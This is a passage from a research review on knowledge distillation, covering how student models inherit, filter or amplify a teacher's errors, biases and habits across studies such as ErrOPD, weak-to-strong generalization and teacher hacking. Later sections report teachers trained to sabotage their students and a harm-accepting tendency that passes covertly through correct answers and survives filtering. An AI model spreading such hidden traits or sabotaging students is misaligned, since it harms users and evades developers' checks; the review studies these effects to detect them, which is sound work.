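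Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small chess models to predict the next move in games between human players. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500 at very low temperature, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its data. The team argues that weaker players often behave like stronger players who make scattered blunders, whereas 1500-rated players do not resemble 2000-rated players who make random errors. Moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied, although the team could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. They also caution that the result shows errors cancelling and is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

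Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the effect using simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made errors on the rest independently of the other experts. A GPT-2 student trained on 100 experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at the ordinary temperature, its accuracy stayed near that of the experts.

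People and models often share misconceptions, which averaging doesn't remove. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways for a student to do better than its sources. If experts write mostly about what they know, the data on each topic come mainly from people who understand it. A student may also combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. Both depend on sources with different knowledge. A dataset from one teacher contains only that teacher's misconceptions, however many examples it has.

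Errors are also least likely to cancel out on the problems the teacher most often gets wrong. If the teacher's pass rate on a problem is 2%, the right answer is the most common one only if each wrong answer appears less than 2% of the time. That can happen when the wrong answers vary widely, but a single common mistake prevents it.

### Drawing on what the student already knows

The student may already have learned something from earlier training that the teacher lacks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the strong model on true labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure is the *performance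 gap recovered*:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

A student that scores 75% when the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90% has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. With an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

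Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model had already learned most of what it needed from its original training data, so the weak labels only had to indicate which task to perform. This makes the results a poor guide to ordinary distillation, where the student is usually smaller than the teacher and less likely to have learned the right answers to questions the teacher gets wrong.

The team also gives reasons why the set-up may have been too easy. The strong model's original training data contained plenty of human-level work on similar tasks. The model may also have lacked the internal features needed to predict a weak model's mistakes, which would have made them hard to copy. A stronger student could copy them more easily.

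Later work has not closed the gap between students trained on a teacher's labels and students trained on true labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) calls this gap persistent and cites theory that attributes it partly to the teacher's systematic mistakes, which students inherit unless the data's structure allows them to make corrections.

### Errors the student cannot fit

Theorists have since tried to say exactly which errors a student inherits. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a compact answer for squared error and a student that learns the closest approximation it can represent. Its error is

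A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the error it would have even with perfect labels, e is the teacher's error, and Pe is the part of that error which the student can represent. The student filters out the rest. It beats the teacher when the part it filters out is larger than A.

Suppose the correct answer is 2x, and the teacher's answers add a ripple with no overall slope. The ripple is a systematic error because it appears in the same place every time. A student that can represent only straight lines cannot fit the ripple, so it still recovers the slope of 2. But if the teacher's answers have a slope of 1.5, the same student learns all of the error, because that error is a straight line. Li and Cai give an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the larger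 part of the teachers' error.

Training choices can also filter out some of the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier theories gave the student: more capacity than the teacher, a stronger or different penalty on complexity, or stopping before it has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds cases where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so a tenfold reduction in the teacher's error would mean a hundredfold reduction in the student's. It also identifies conditions that give no improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the weak teacher must itself generalise well, and that too much training on its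 labels leads the student to overfit them.

Most of this theory concerns linear models or simple networks, so it gives little indication of how much teacher error a large language model would filter out. But it explains why an error that is both consistent and easy to learn is hard to remove. Averaging doesn't cancel the error because the wrong answer is the teacher's most common one for that kind of input. Prior knowledge helps only if the student already has a better answer and training doesn't overwrite it. A limited student may fail to fit a complicated mistake, but almost any useful student can represent a rule as simple as "call this kind of cubic a sigmoid".

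Comparing several teachers does not reliably expose such an error either, because a mistake they all make does not change how they disagree. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each teacher gives the same answers in both, but the true answers differ, and so does the best way to weight the teachers. Even unlimited unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two situations, so a developer needs either some true answers or reliable outside knowledge of how the teachers err. A modest number of true answers can be enough, because they only have to settle the few differences that affect how to weight the teachers.

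## What have experiments found passing from teacher to student?

In *ErrOPD* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues planted a known error in several teachers, trained students from them in different ways, and counted how often the students made the same error. The rate depended heavily on the training method.

The task was to score eight items, such as products for a shopping search, and return the scores as a list in JSON, a standard data format. The team fine-tuned each teacher on lists, about 20% of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then ended the list early in 19–22% of their answers. Before distillation, the students did this in at most one answer in 808.

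These teachers could write all eight entries and usually did, so the error was a *habit*. Discarding the short lists would leave plenty of good ones from the same teacher. A teacher can also make an error because of an *inability*, meaning that it cannot do better. Filtering doesn't help then, because the teacher never writes a correct answer to keep.

The team compared ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text with two forms of on-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers. The two forms use opposite directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The last three columns show how many percentage points each method added to the student's error rate.

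| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Teacher's text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B from Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B from Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B from Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B from Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B from Qwen3.5-9B | 22.0% | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
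| Olmo-3-7B from Olmo-3.1-32B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |

Students trained on the teacher's text made the error about as often as the teacher did. In 42 training steps, forward KL added 13 to 23 points and reverse KL added almost nothing.

### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

The value of the KL divergence depends on which of the two sets of probabilities comes first. If q(a) is again the teacher's probability for token a and π(a) the student's, then

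forward KL = Σ q(a) log(q(a) / π(a))

reverse KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / q(a))

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is large when the student gives low probability to tokens the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a token the student almost never writes adds almost nothing to the sum, however often the teacher writes it.

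In the experiment, the forward version drew one token from the teacher at each position in the student's answer and made that token more probable. The reverse version scored the token the student had written, as in the Thinking Machines method.

Suppose the student has just finished the seventh item. The teacher would end the list here with probability q = 0.2, and the student with probability p = 0.0007. Under forward KL, a fifth of the tokens drawn from the teacher here end the list, so training often pushes the student towards the error. Under reverse KL, ending the list would earn a high score, log(0.2/0.0007) ≈ 5.7. But the student ends the list here only seven times in 10,000, so training almost never applies that score.

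For a choice between two tokens, Li and colleagues calculate how fast the log-odds of the error, log(p/(1 − p)), rise in the student:

forward KL: 2η(q − p)

reverse KL: 2ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

Here η is the learning rate, and logit p is the log-odds. With the numbers above, the speed is about 0.4η for forward KL and 0.008η for reverse KL, so forward KL starts out about 50 times faster. Both speeds fall to zero only when p equals q. In principle, both methods end with the student making the error as often as the teacher, but reverse KL takes much longer.

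The team tested this explanation by enlarging reverse KL's updates to match the size of forward KL's, but only at the point where the student either ends the list or continues it. The students then adopted the error in both model pairs tested. For Qwen3, tripling the update at that point was enough.

This is good evidence that the size of the update matters, but the formula predicts the speed poorly. For Qwen3 it predicts a rise of 1.7 points over the 42 steps, but the experiment found no rise. One likely reason is that a model uses the same parameters for many decisions, so training on other parts of the text also changes this decision.

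### When reverse KL passes the error on

The contrast held for other planted errors, including a duplicated item and database queries that returned two rows instead of one. It also held for teachers that ended the list early in 2% to 78% of their answers. Reverse KL delayed the error but did not reliably block it.

When training lasted 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight Qwen3 runs adopted the error and ended at 17–20%, close to the teacher's rate. The other five stayed near zero. The runs differed only by random variation, so one run without the error is weak evidence that the next will avoid it.

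A student that already makes the error occasionally is much more likely to pick it up from the teacher. Qwen3 students that started with an error rate of 0.11%, or about one answer in 900, reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. In another model pair, the threshold for the starting rate was between 0.09% and 0.33%. A developer could easily miss an error this rare in a test of a few hundred answers.

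A teacher's rare error can also pass to a student while training corrects a more common error in the student. In one experiment, researchers made a student that often wrote too many list entries, then trained it with a teacher that occasionally wrote too few. Training with reverse KL corrected the long lists but raised the rate of short lists by 9 percentage points. A teacher without this fault corrected the long lists just as well and did not pass on short ones.

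Standard tests may not reveal any of this, because many use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token. A Qwen3 student that ends a fifth of its lists early when sampled still assigns most of the probability to continuing, so its greedy answers look nearly perfect. Greedy tests did show some damage in the Llama and Olmo students. The team recommends also testing students on sampled answers.

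Each of these errors depends on a single token, which makes them easy to study but unlike many real faults. In a maths experiment with about 57 times as much training, students picked up phrases that the teacher used naturally and the students had never used before. The delay may therefore matter less for ordinary habits in a long training run.

### Mistakes in speech transcripts

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, a 2026 paper by Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, reports a similar contrast with errors that nobody planted. The teacher was Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which transcribed 54 hours of phone calls to banks. The student was a speech model that had trained only on audiobooks. Whisper's mistakes are closer to inabilities than planted errors are, because it had trouble making out the words.

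Students fine-tuned on Whisper's transcripts reproduced nearly 100% of its wrong words. The team then used the same transcripts to calculate a reward. The student wrote four transcripts of each clip, and training favoured those that matched Whisper's more closely than the average of the four. Trained this way, the student copied 68% of the wrong words when Whisper's transcript had one error, but 27% when it had 11 or more.

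Suppose Whisper writes "lone" where the caller said "loan". If all four of the student's attempts contain "loan", they all lose the same amount of reward, and the comparison between them doesn't change. Training can favour "lone" only if at least one attempt contains it. Before training, Whisper's wrong words appeared in 10–30% of the student's attempts. Even a student that transcribes poorly can be protected in this way, because it rarely makes the same mistakes as its teacher.

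The gain in accuracy was large. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken:

| Source of the training transcripts | Error rate of those transcripts | Student after fine-tuning | Student after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4% | 32.1% | 14.1% |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Human transcribers | – | 10.3% | 10.8% |

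With human transcripts, fine-tuning was slightly better than the reward method, so the reward method's advantage comes from how it handles errors. The order of training also matters. When the team fine-tuned the student before using the reward, Whisper's wrong words appeared in more than 95% of the student's attempts, and most of the benefit disappeared.

A method that trains a student only on what it writes can also keep it from learning something useful. Kumar and colleagues could not apply the reward directly to Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese or Serbian, because their English-trained student wrote every attempt as English-like text and first needed fine-tuning to learn the script. In ErrOPD, Li and colleagues leave open whether reverse KL would delay a rare good behaviour as much as it delays a rare error.

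### Getting closer to the teacher and further from the truth

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025), Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues tested whether a student can get worse by copying its teacher more closely. This is hard to check on real tasks because nobody has the complete set of correct answers and their probabilities, so they used a third model, the *oracle*, as the ground truth.

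The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. The teacher and student were smaller T5 models, with 77 million to 800 million parameters. Both first trained on a limited set of the oracle's answers, so the teacher was an imperfect copy of the oracle. The student then trained on the teacher's token probabilities. Throughout, the team tracked the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts the student had not trained on.

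Over 50 passes through a fixed set of the teacher's answers, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The team calls this *teacher hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Teacher hacking differs from ordinary overfitting because the student still improves at imitating the teacher on new prompts.

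The problem did not occur when the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for each pass, or when the student made only one to three passes over the fixed data. So the result is mainly a reason not to reuse a small dataset many times.

The variety of prompts mattered too. The team kept the dataset the same size but used half as many prompts with two teacher answers each, or a fifth as many with five. The student matched the teacher about as well as before but moved further from the oracle. Keeping all the prompts and adding more answers to each reduced the problem.

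Hara and Hino showed in theory that imitation error can fall while true error grows. Tiapkin and colleagues observed this in language models, although small ones by current standards. They also suggest a warning sign that can be checked without an oracle. With fresh data, the student's distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but with fixed data it departed from that line when teacher hacking set in.

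### Style without ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that some things pass from teacher to student much more easily than others. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, however, the students did no better than before imitation training, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. In one example, a student's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's, but its claims were wrong, which raters without expertise or much time could easily miss.

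The students picked up ChatGPT's habits of presentation but learned little of the knowledge behind them. ChatGPT had that knowledge, so the students did not inherit the gap from it. Narrower imitation worked better. After training on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of one benchmark, a student came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark.

The study's pessimistic conclusion about students' abilities now looks dated. Its students were weak models, and their training data consisted mostly of general conversations. Later datasets of reasoning traces, such as OpenThoughts, have helped small models solve competition mathematics. But a student can still learn a convincing style without learning to give correct answers, so how its answers sound is not a good way to judge it.

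Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, looked at a wider set of traits. They tested six teacher-student pairs, with two Llama 2 models and Mixtral-8x7B as students and the smaller Llama 2 and Mixtral as teachers. The teachers answered the everyday prompts from Alpaca, none of which was meant to bring out a particular trait.

Some students' answers more than doubled in length after distillation. Training a student on another model's answers changed length more than training it on its own. Five of the six students also became at least 8% more toxic, with the largest increase about 40%.

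Students did not always become more like their teachers, since some measures of social bias fell in a student even when the teacher was more biased. Training the larger Llama 2 on the smaller one's answers lowered most of its bias scores but raised its score for disability bias from 7.7% to 13.9%. The rise in toxicity may have a cause other than the teacher, because fine-tuning on harmless instructions can weaken a model's earlier safety training. A change after distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student inherited it from the teacher, unless another teacher produces a different change.

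The evidence on judging is stronger because it includes that comparison. In these tests, models chose the better of two answers. Training the small Llama 2 on Mixtral's answers raised its agreement with Mixtral by 13 points and with people by 4.6, and its preference for longer answers by 3.5. Training Mixtral on Llama 2's answers lowered its agreement with people by 9.9 points. Students also became more likely to prefer answers from their teacher's model family, but the student's base model influenced its choices more than the training data did.

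This could distort a pipeline that uses a student as a verifier, because the approval of a student that shares its teacher's preferences is less independent than it appears.

### Social bias at different shares of synthetic data

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed real training examples with deliberately biased synthetic ones, which made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the total. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on its own output, so the experiment tests how a model reinforces its own biases more than how one model passes biases to another.

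In a test of matching biographies to professions, adding biased data made the model more accurate for men and less accurate for women. The salaries it recommended rose for both, but more for men. The model also got worse at tasks that depend directly on recognising prejudice, such as detecting misogyny, even when the share of biased data was low, and worse still when it was higher.

On tasks less closely connected to the bias, however, performance generally improved when synthetic data made up 10% or 20% of the total. The team suggests that the extra data helped the model generalise. After training on 50% biased data, GPT-4o-mini moved in the opposite direction on gender, recommending higher salaries for women and lower ones for men. The team guesses that its earlier fairness training had made it more sensitive to gender bias, but they did not test this.

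Over several rounds of training, with new synthetic data making up half the training data each time, the salary gap widened, and accuracy on the biography task eventually fell for men as well as women. The share of synthetic data is therefore a poor guide to risk by itself, because the task, the model's earlier training and the number of rounds all affected the outcome.

### Confidence and noise

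Cui and Pei, whose formula separates a teacher's bias from its noise, also tested whether a teacher's uncertainty passes to its students. They added random noise to a teacher that predicted Boston house prices and trained 1,000 students at each noise level. The disagreement between students grew in proportion to the variance of the noise with linear regression, and faster than that with small neural networks. Both kinds of students became less accurate as the noise increased.

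In simple classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, students were about as uncertain as their teachers. With language models, however, raising the sampling temperature of a GPT-2 teacher barely changed how much its students disagreed with each other. Students trained on one answer per question also gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher, as if the answer they had seen were the only possible one. This last finding is shaky because, in another experiment in the same paper, students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

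Cui and Pei found that averaging five teacher answers per question lowered their estimate of the "systematic noise" that distillation itself introduces from 0.173 to 0.136. It also roughly doubled the match between the teacher's variability and the student's, measured by R², to 0.144, which is still low on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The evidence of overconfidence is better in older classifiers. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) studied shortcuts, which are cues that usually give the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a model might recognise waterbirds by the water behind them and then fail on a duck standing in a field. The team measured how much performance dropped from ordinary test cases to cases where the shortcut fails, using BERT and T5 language models and image classifiers.

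The drop was generally larger for students than for their teachers. The students' smaller size alone could explain this, so the team also trained models of the same size without a teacher. Compared with those models, the distilled ones did better on ordinary cases but almost the same on difficult ones, so the gap between ordinary and difficult cases was wider. The distilled models were also more confident. A bigger teacher did not reliably help, and for the smallest students it sometimes widened the gap.

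So a student can rely on a shortcut more than its teacher does, even though the teacher partly avoids it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training a student to match the teacher's probabilities also passes on the teacher's remaining bias, and that a small student lacks the capacity to learn the more robust features.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, examined the scores that a student receives in on-policy distillation. They had small Gemma and Qwen students write several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong, and compared the solutions' distillation losses. A lower loss means the teacher's probabilities favoured a solution more, relative to the student's. On 22–66% of prompts, depending on the models and the task, a wrong solution had a lower loss than a right one. The highest figures came from difficult knowledge questions. Larger teachers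 were only slightly better overall, and on those questions the largest Qwen teacher was worse than the smallest.

This result adds detail to the earlier warning that a teacher good at solving problems may be poor at judging a student's attempts. A developer who relies only on the teacher's scores will sometimes reward the student for reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. The result does not mean that 22–66% of the training signal is wrong, because most tokens in a failed solution may be reasonable.

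Zhan and colleagues also trained teachers to make their students worse without losing accuracy themselves. One Gemma teacher scored 65% on maths problems, about the same as before, but its student's score fell from 41% to 17%. Some students gave fluent false answers, and others reached a correct result and then abandoned it. Given the same partial solutions, teachers kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time. The students' failures therefore came from distillation rather than from copying the teacher's mistakes.

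The team suggests that some of the overconfidence starts with reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for guessing, and then passes to the student. That is plausible, but students of sabotaged teachers are a weak test of it. They show that distillation can produce an overconfident student, but not how often an ordinary teacher passes on its own overconfidence.

### Habits carried by correct answers

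All the habits described so far were visible in the training text, or could have been. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether a teacher can pass on a tendency through correct answers unrelated to it.

In one experiment, researchers used 22 short scenarios to make two versions of Qwen3-32B. One was more willing to accept a risk of harming people to meet a goal, and the other was less willing. On a benchmark of such choices, the first avoided harm 25% of the time and the second 56%. The two versions scored almost the same on knowledge and science tests.

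Both teachers then answered science, technology and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They trained three smaller models, one of them an older Qwen model, on each teacher's answers and gave these students the choices about harm.

Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 58.7% of the time when trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and 31.0% when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The students also improved on the knowledge test, so they acquired the teacher's habit along with its ability. Checking answers against a key cannot filter out a tendency like this, because every answer that carries it is correct.

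The effect was weaker when both teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and the Granite student showed little difference in that case. The effect also did not extend consistently to refusing harmful requests. The researchers deliberately gave these teachers opposite tendencies, so two ordinary teachers might differ much less.

To find what carried the tendency, Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two teachers would write different next tokens. These made up about 2% of the text and often fell on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of the training loss cut the difference between the Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out as many random positions did not consistently reduce it. When other models paraphrased the answers before training, the difference shrank in some cases but never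 disappeared.

Reverse KL did not block this habit either. When the students wrote their own answers and the two teachers only scored them, the harm-avoidance rates still differed by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite. This result is compatible with ErrOPD, where the planted list error depended on one token that the student almost never wrote. A general tendency can affect many small choices that the student already makes, and reverse KL changes those choices quickly. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for other traits that pass through reverse KL.

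Tang and Yen then tried to remove the tendency with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. Harm avoidance rose from 28.1% to 65.5% in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher. But the same training raised harm avoidance from 44.7% to 72.5% in a student of the unmodified teacher, so a difference of 7 points remained.

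## Why can students learn from wrong solutions?

In several experiments, students got better at maths after training only on solutions that ended in the wrong answer. This seems to conflict with the planted list error, which students copied about as often as their teacher made it. The most likely explanation is that wrong solutions still contain many correct steps, while the mistakes vary between solutions. That doesn't apply to every kind of wrong example, and some of the results are weaker than they first appear.

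### Students trained only on wrong answers

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared human-written solutions with solutions from a teacher model, Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, which has 27 billion parameters. The teacher attempted each problem 64 times, and the team took one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer, when available. For MATH, this gave 5,809 right and 6,076 wrong solutions, compared with 7,500 human ones. The teacher rarely failed on GSM8K, so each GSM8K set had only 594 examples. The team also used Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target, which has no human solutions.

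The table shows each student's best score during training. The "before training" column gives the higher of the student's two scores from before training, one with no examples in the prompt and one with four worked examples.

| Student and test | Before training | Human solutions | Wrong model solutions | Right model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
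| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 53% | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 6% | – | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 16% | – | 21% | 38% |

On GSM8K, students trained on wrong model solutions scored 11 and 20 points higher than those trained on correct human ones. The result on MATH is less certain, because Llama's average score, as opposed to its best, was 15% with the wrong solutions and 17% with the human ones. The human solutions were also a weak baseline, since in three cases students trained on them did no better than with four examples in the prompt. On Countdown, where one mistake makes the answer wrong, training on right solutions worked far better than training on wrong ones.

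Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger comparison of right and wrong solutions from one teacher. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, of which 22,222 were right and 25,778 were wrong. The team trained separate students on each set and averaged their scores on five maths benchmarks:

| Student | Before training | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
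|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these students and two versions of the training objective, wrong solutions gave 94.7% of the gain that right ones did. The pattern held with a Gemma teacher, with longer traces, and with science questions instead of maths. Adding 2,560 wrong solutions to 512 right ones raised the smallest student's average from 20.4% to 26.4%, but the benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew.

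However, the two sets do not cover the same problems. The set of wrong solutions includes problems that the teacher never solves and leaves out those it always solves, so its problems are harder on average. This may have made up for some of the harm from the mistakes.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Hint Tuning*, but it is much weaker evidence. To make a reasoning model use fewer tokens, they had it attempt 1,000 difficult problems, shortened many of its traces, and trained it on the full set. Only 421 of the traces had reached the right answer. The model scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on HMMT25, another maths competition, after training on all 1,000 traces, compared with 43.3% and 33.3% after training on only the 421 correct ones.

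Each competition has 30 problems, so the AIME gap amounts to two problems, and the unfiltered set had more than twice as many examples. The model scored 73.3% on the AIME before this training, so both datasets lowered its score. The model appears to be Qwen3-4B-Thinking. If so, the 53.3% may be partly luck, because that model fell from 39.4% to 32.7% on HMMT25 in the team's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem.

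### How much of a wrong solution is wrong?

"Right" and "wrong" in these experiments refer only to the final answer. In one MATH problem, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course. There are nine ways to do this: three with both maths courses, three with only Algebra, and three with only Geometry. One of Gemma's solutions splits the problem into these cases correctly but counts six choices instead of three in each of the last two, and gets 15. Another uses muddled, overlapping cases that happen to add up to nine. A filter on the final answer would keep the muddled solution and discard the one with the better method.

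Chandra and colleagues read 20 wrong-answer solutions from two teachers and judged that 13 had only minor problems. Six of 20 right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed. The samples are small, but they suggest that the right and wrong datasets differ less than their names imply.

The student also learns to predict every token in a solution. The solutions that Yu and colleagues used averaged about 1,300 tokens. If a mistake and its consequences take up 100 tokens in a solution of that length, more than 90% of the text is still correct.

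If students learn from the sound steps, then removing those steps should hurt. Chandra and colleagues tested this by having Gemma write deliberately absurd solutions. In one, it multiplied a ratio of lemons to lemonade by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed these into the right solutions and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result:

| Share of absurd solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
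|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

When trained only on absurd solutions, the student scored below the 12% it had reached before training, when the prompt contained no examples. So wrong solutions stop helping when the working is wrong throughout. Yu and colleagues also say their conclusion applies most directly to local mistakes. Many of their wrong solutions were nearly correct, with a late arithmetic slip or a wrong starting index.

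### Is the text easier to learn from?

Chandra and colleagues also argue that students learn more easily from text that resembles their own. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's average penalty per token was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.58 on Gemma's solutions, whether right or wrong. Those penalties correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 56%.

To test the idea, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without adding new details. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's best MATH score from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B also did better with the paraphrases than with the teacher's own correct solutions (34%). Fan and colleagues found something similar. When they replaced their model's own traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, the AIME score fell from 50.0% to 43.3% and the HMMT25 score from 53.3% to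 26.7%, though this comparison uses the same 30-problem tests.

Familiar text cannot be the whole explanation. The absurd solutions had a starting penalty of 0.59, almost the same as that of the right ones, but led to a score 15 points lower. Paraphrasing also lowered the text's perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model, only from 4.00 to 3.87. The paraphrases may have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the steps clearer.

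### What could the student already do?

A student that can already do most of the maths has less need for correct answers. It may mainly need to learn how to work through a problem, for example by breaking it into parts, writing out each step, and carrying on to an answer. Yu and colleagues favour this explanation, and it has good support.

Before training, the smallest student solved 6.9% of problems on a single attempt, and 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on wrong solutions raised the single-attempt rate to 25.9%, but the 16-attempt rate only to 56.1%. The student mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Some of that gain may come simply from finishing solutions and stating answers in the expected form.

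The team also retested students on their training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained only on wrong answers to its problems, but its accuracy on them rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. The student trained on right answers reached 36.4%, so it made little difference that the answers were wrong.

In another experiment, the team chose problems that a student already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on many solutions to these easy problems helped almost as much as training on 3,000 random ones. The students can't have gained much from the answers, because they could already produce them in most attempts.

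This explanation also fits the exception in the first table. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 53% on MATH before training, and no set of solutions raised that score by more than 3 points. On Countdown, where it scored at most 9% before training, even wrong solutions raised its score to 18%.

Fan and colleagues offer a different reason for keeping wrong traces: filtering removes the long attempts at hard problems. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in their full set and 8,300 in the filtered one. Losing those attempts could explain why an unfiltered dataset sometimes beats a filtered one, since hard problems are valuable to students. But they did not compare sets of equal size, so the extra examples alone might account for the difference. Their explanation also doesn't show why a student can learn from wrong solutions alone.

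### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Bad reasoning behind right answers is usually hard to measure. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school-maths problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations.

On problems with 15 operations, the main model was correct 98.8% of the time, and only 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. On the hardest problems, with 23 operations, it was correct 58.0% of the time, and 31.6% of its correct answers had an invalid trace.

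Nearly half of these invalid traces were too garbled for the program to read. In most of the others, the model used the wrong quantity at some step but still reached the right answer by coincidence, either because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or because the model later multiplied the result by zero. Such coincidences are unusually common in this benchmark because its arithmetic allows only 23 different values, so the 31.6% is a poor estimate for ordinary maths. However, the increase with difficulty matches what human experts found when they re-marked accepted answers.

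The team also trained models on *swapped* traces, in which each problem came with the reasoning for a different problem, followed by its own correct answer. These models answered 82% of familiar problems correctly without writing a single valid trace, but they were less accurate than models trained on answers alone, which scored 87.6%. Most of the swapped models' correct answers were on short problems, and they scored 19.9% on problems with 15 operations.

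A more informative test scrambled roughly the first 30% of sentences in each trace and left the rest intact. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on these traces scored 74.9%, compared with 24.7% for the model trained without traces, even though none of the traces it produced passed the check. An invalid trace can evidently help if it keeps the relevant numbers and some real working.

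Swapped traces did much better in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), where models with about 380 million parameters learned to find paths through mazes from 500,000 examples. Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of mazes of the type they were trained on. Adding a valid record of a search algorithm's steps to each example raised this to 79.9%, and adding a record from an unrelated maze instead raised it to 83.3%.

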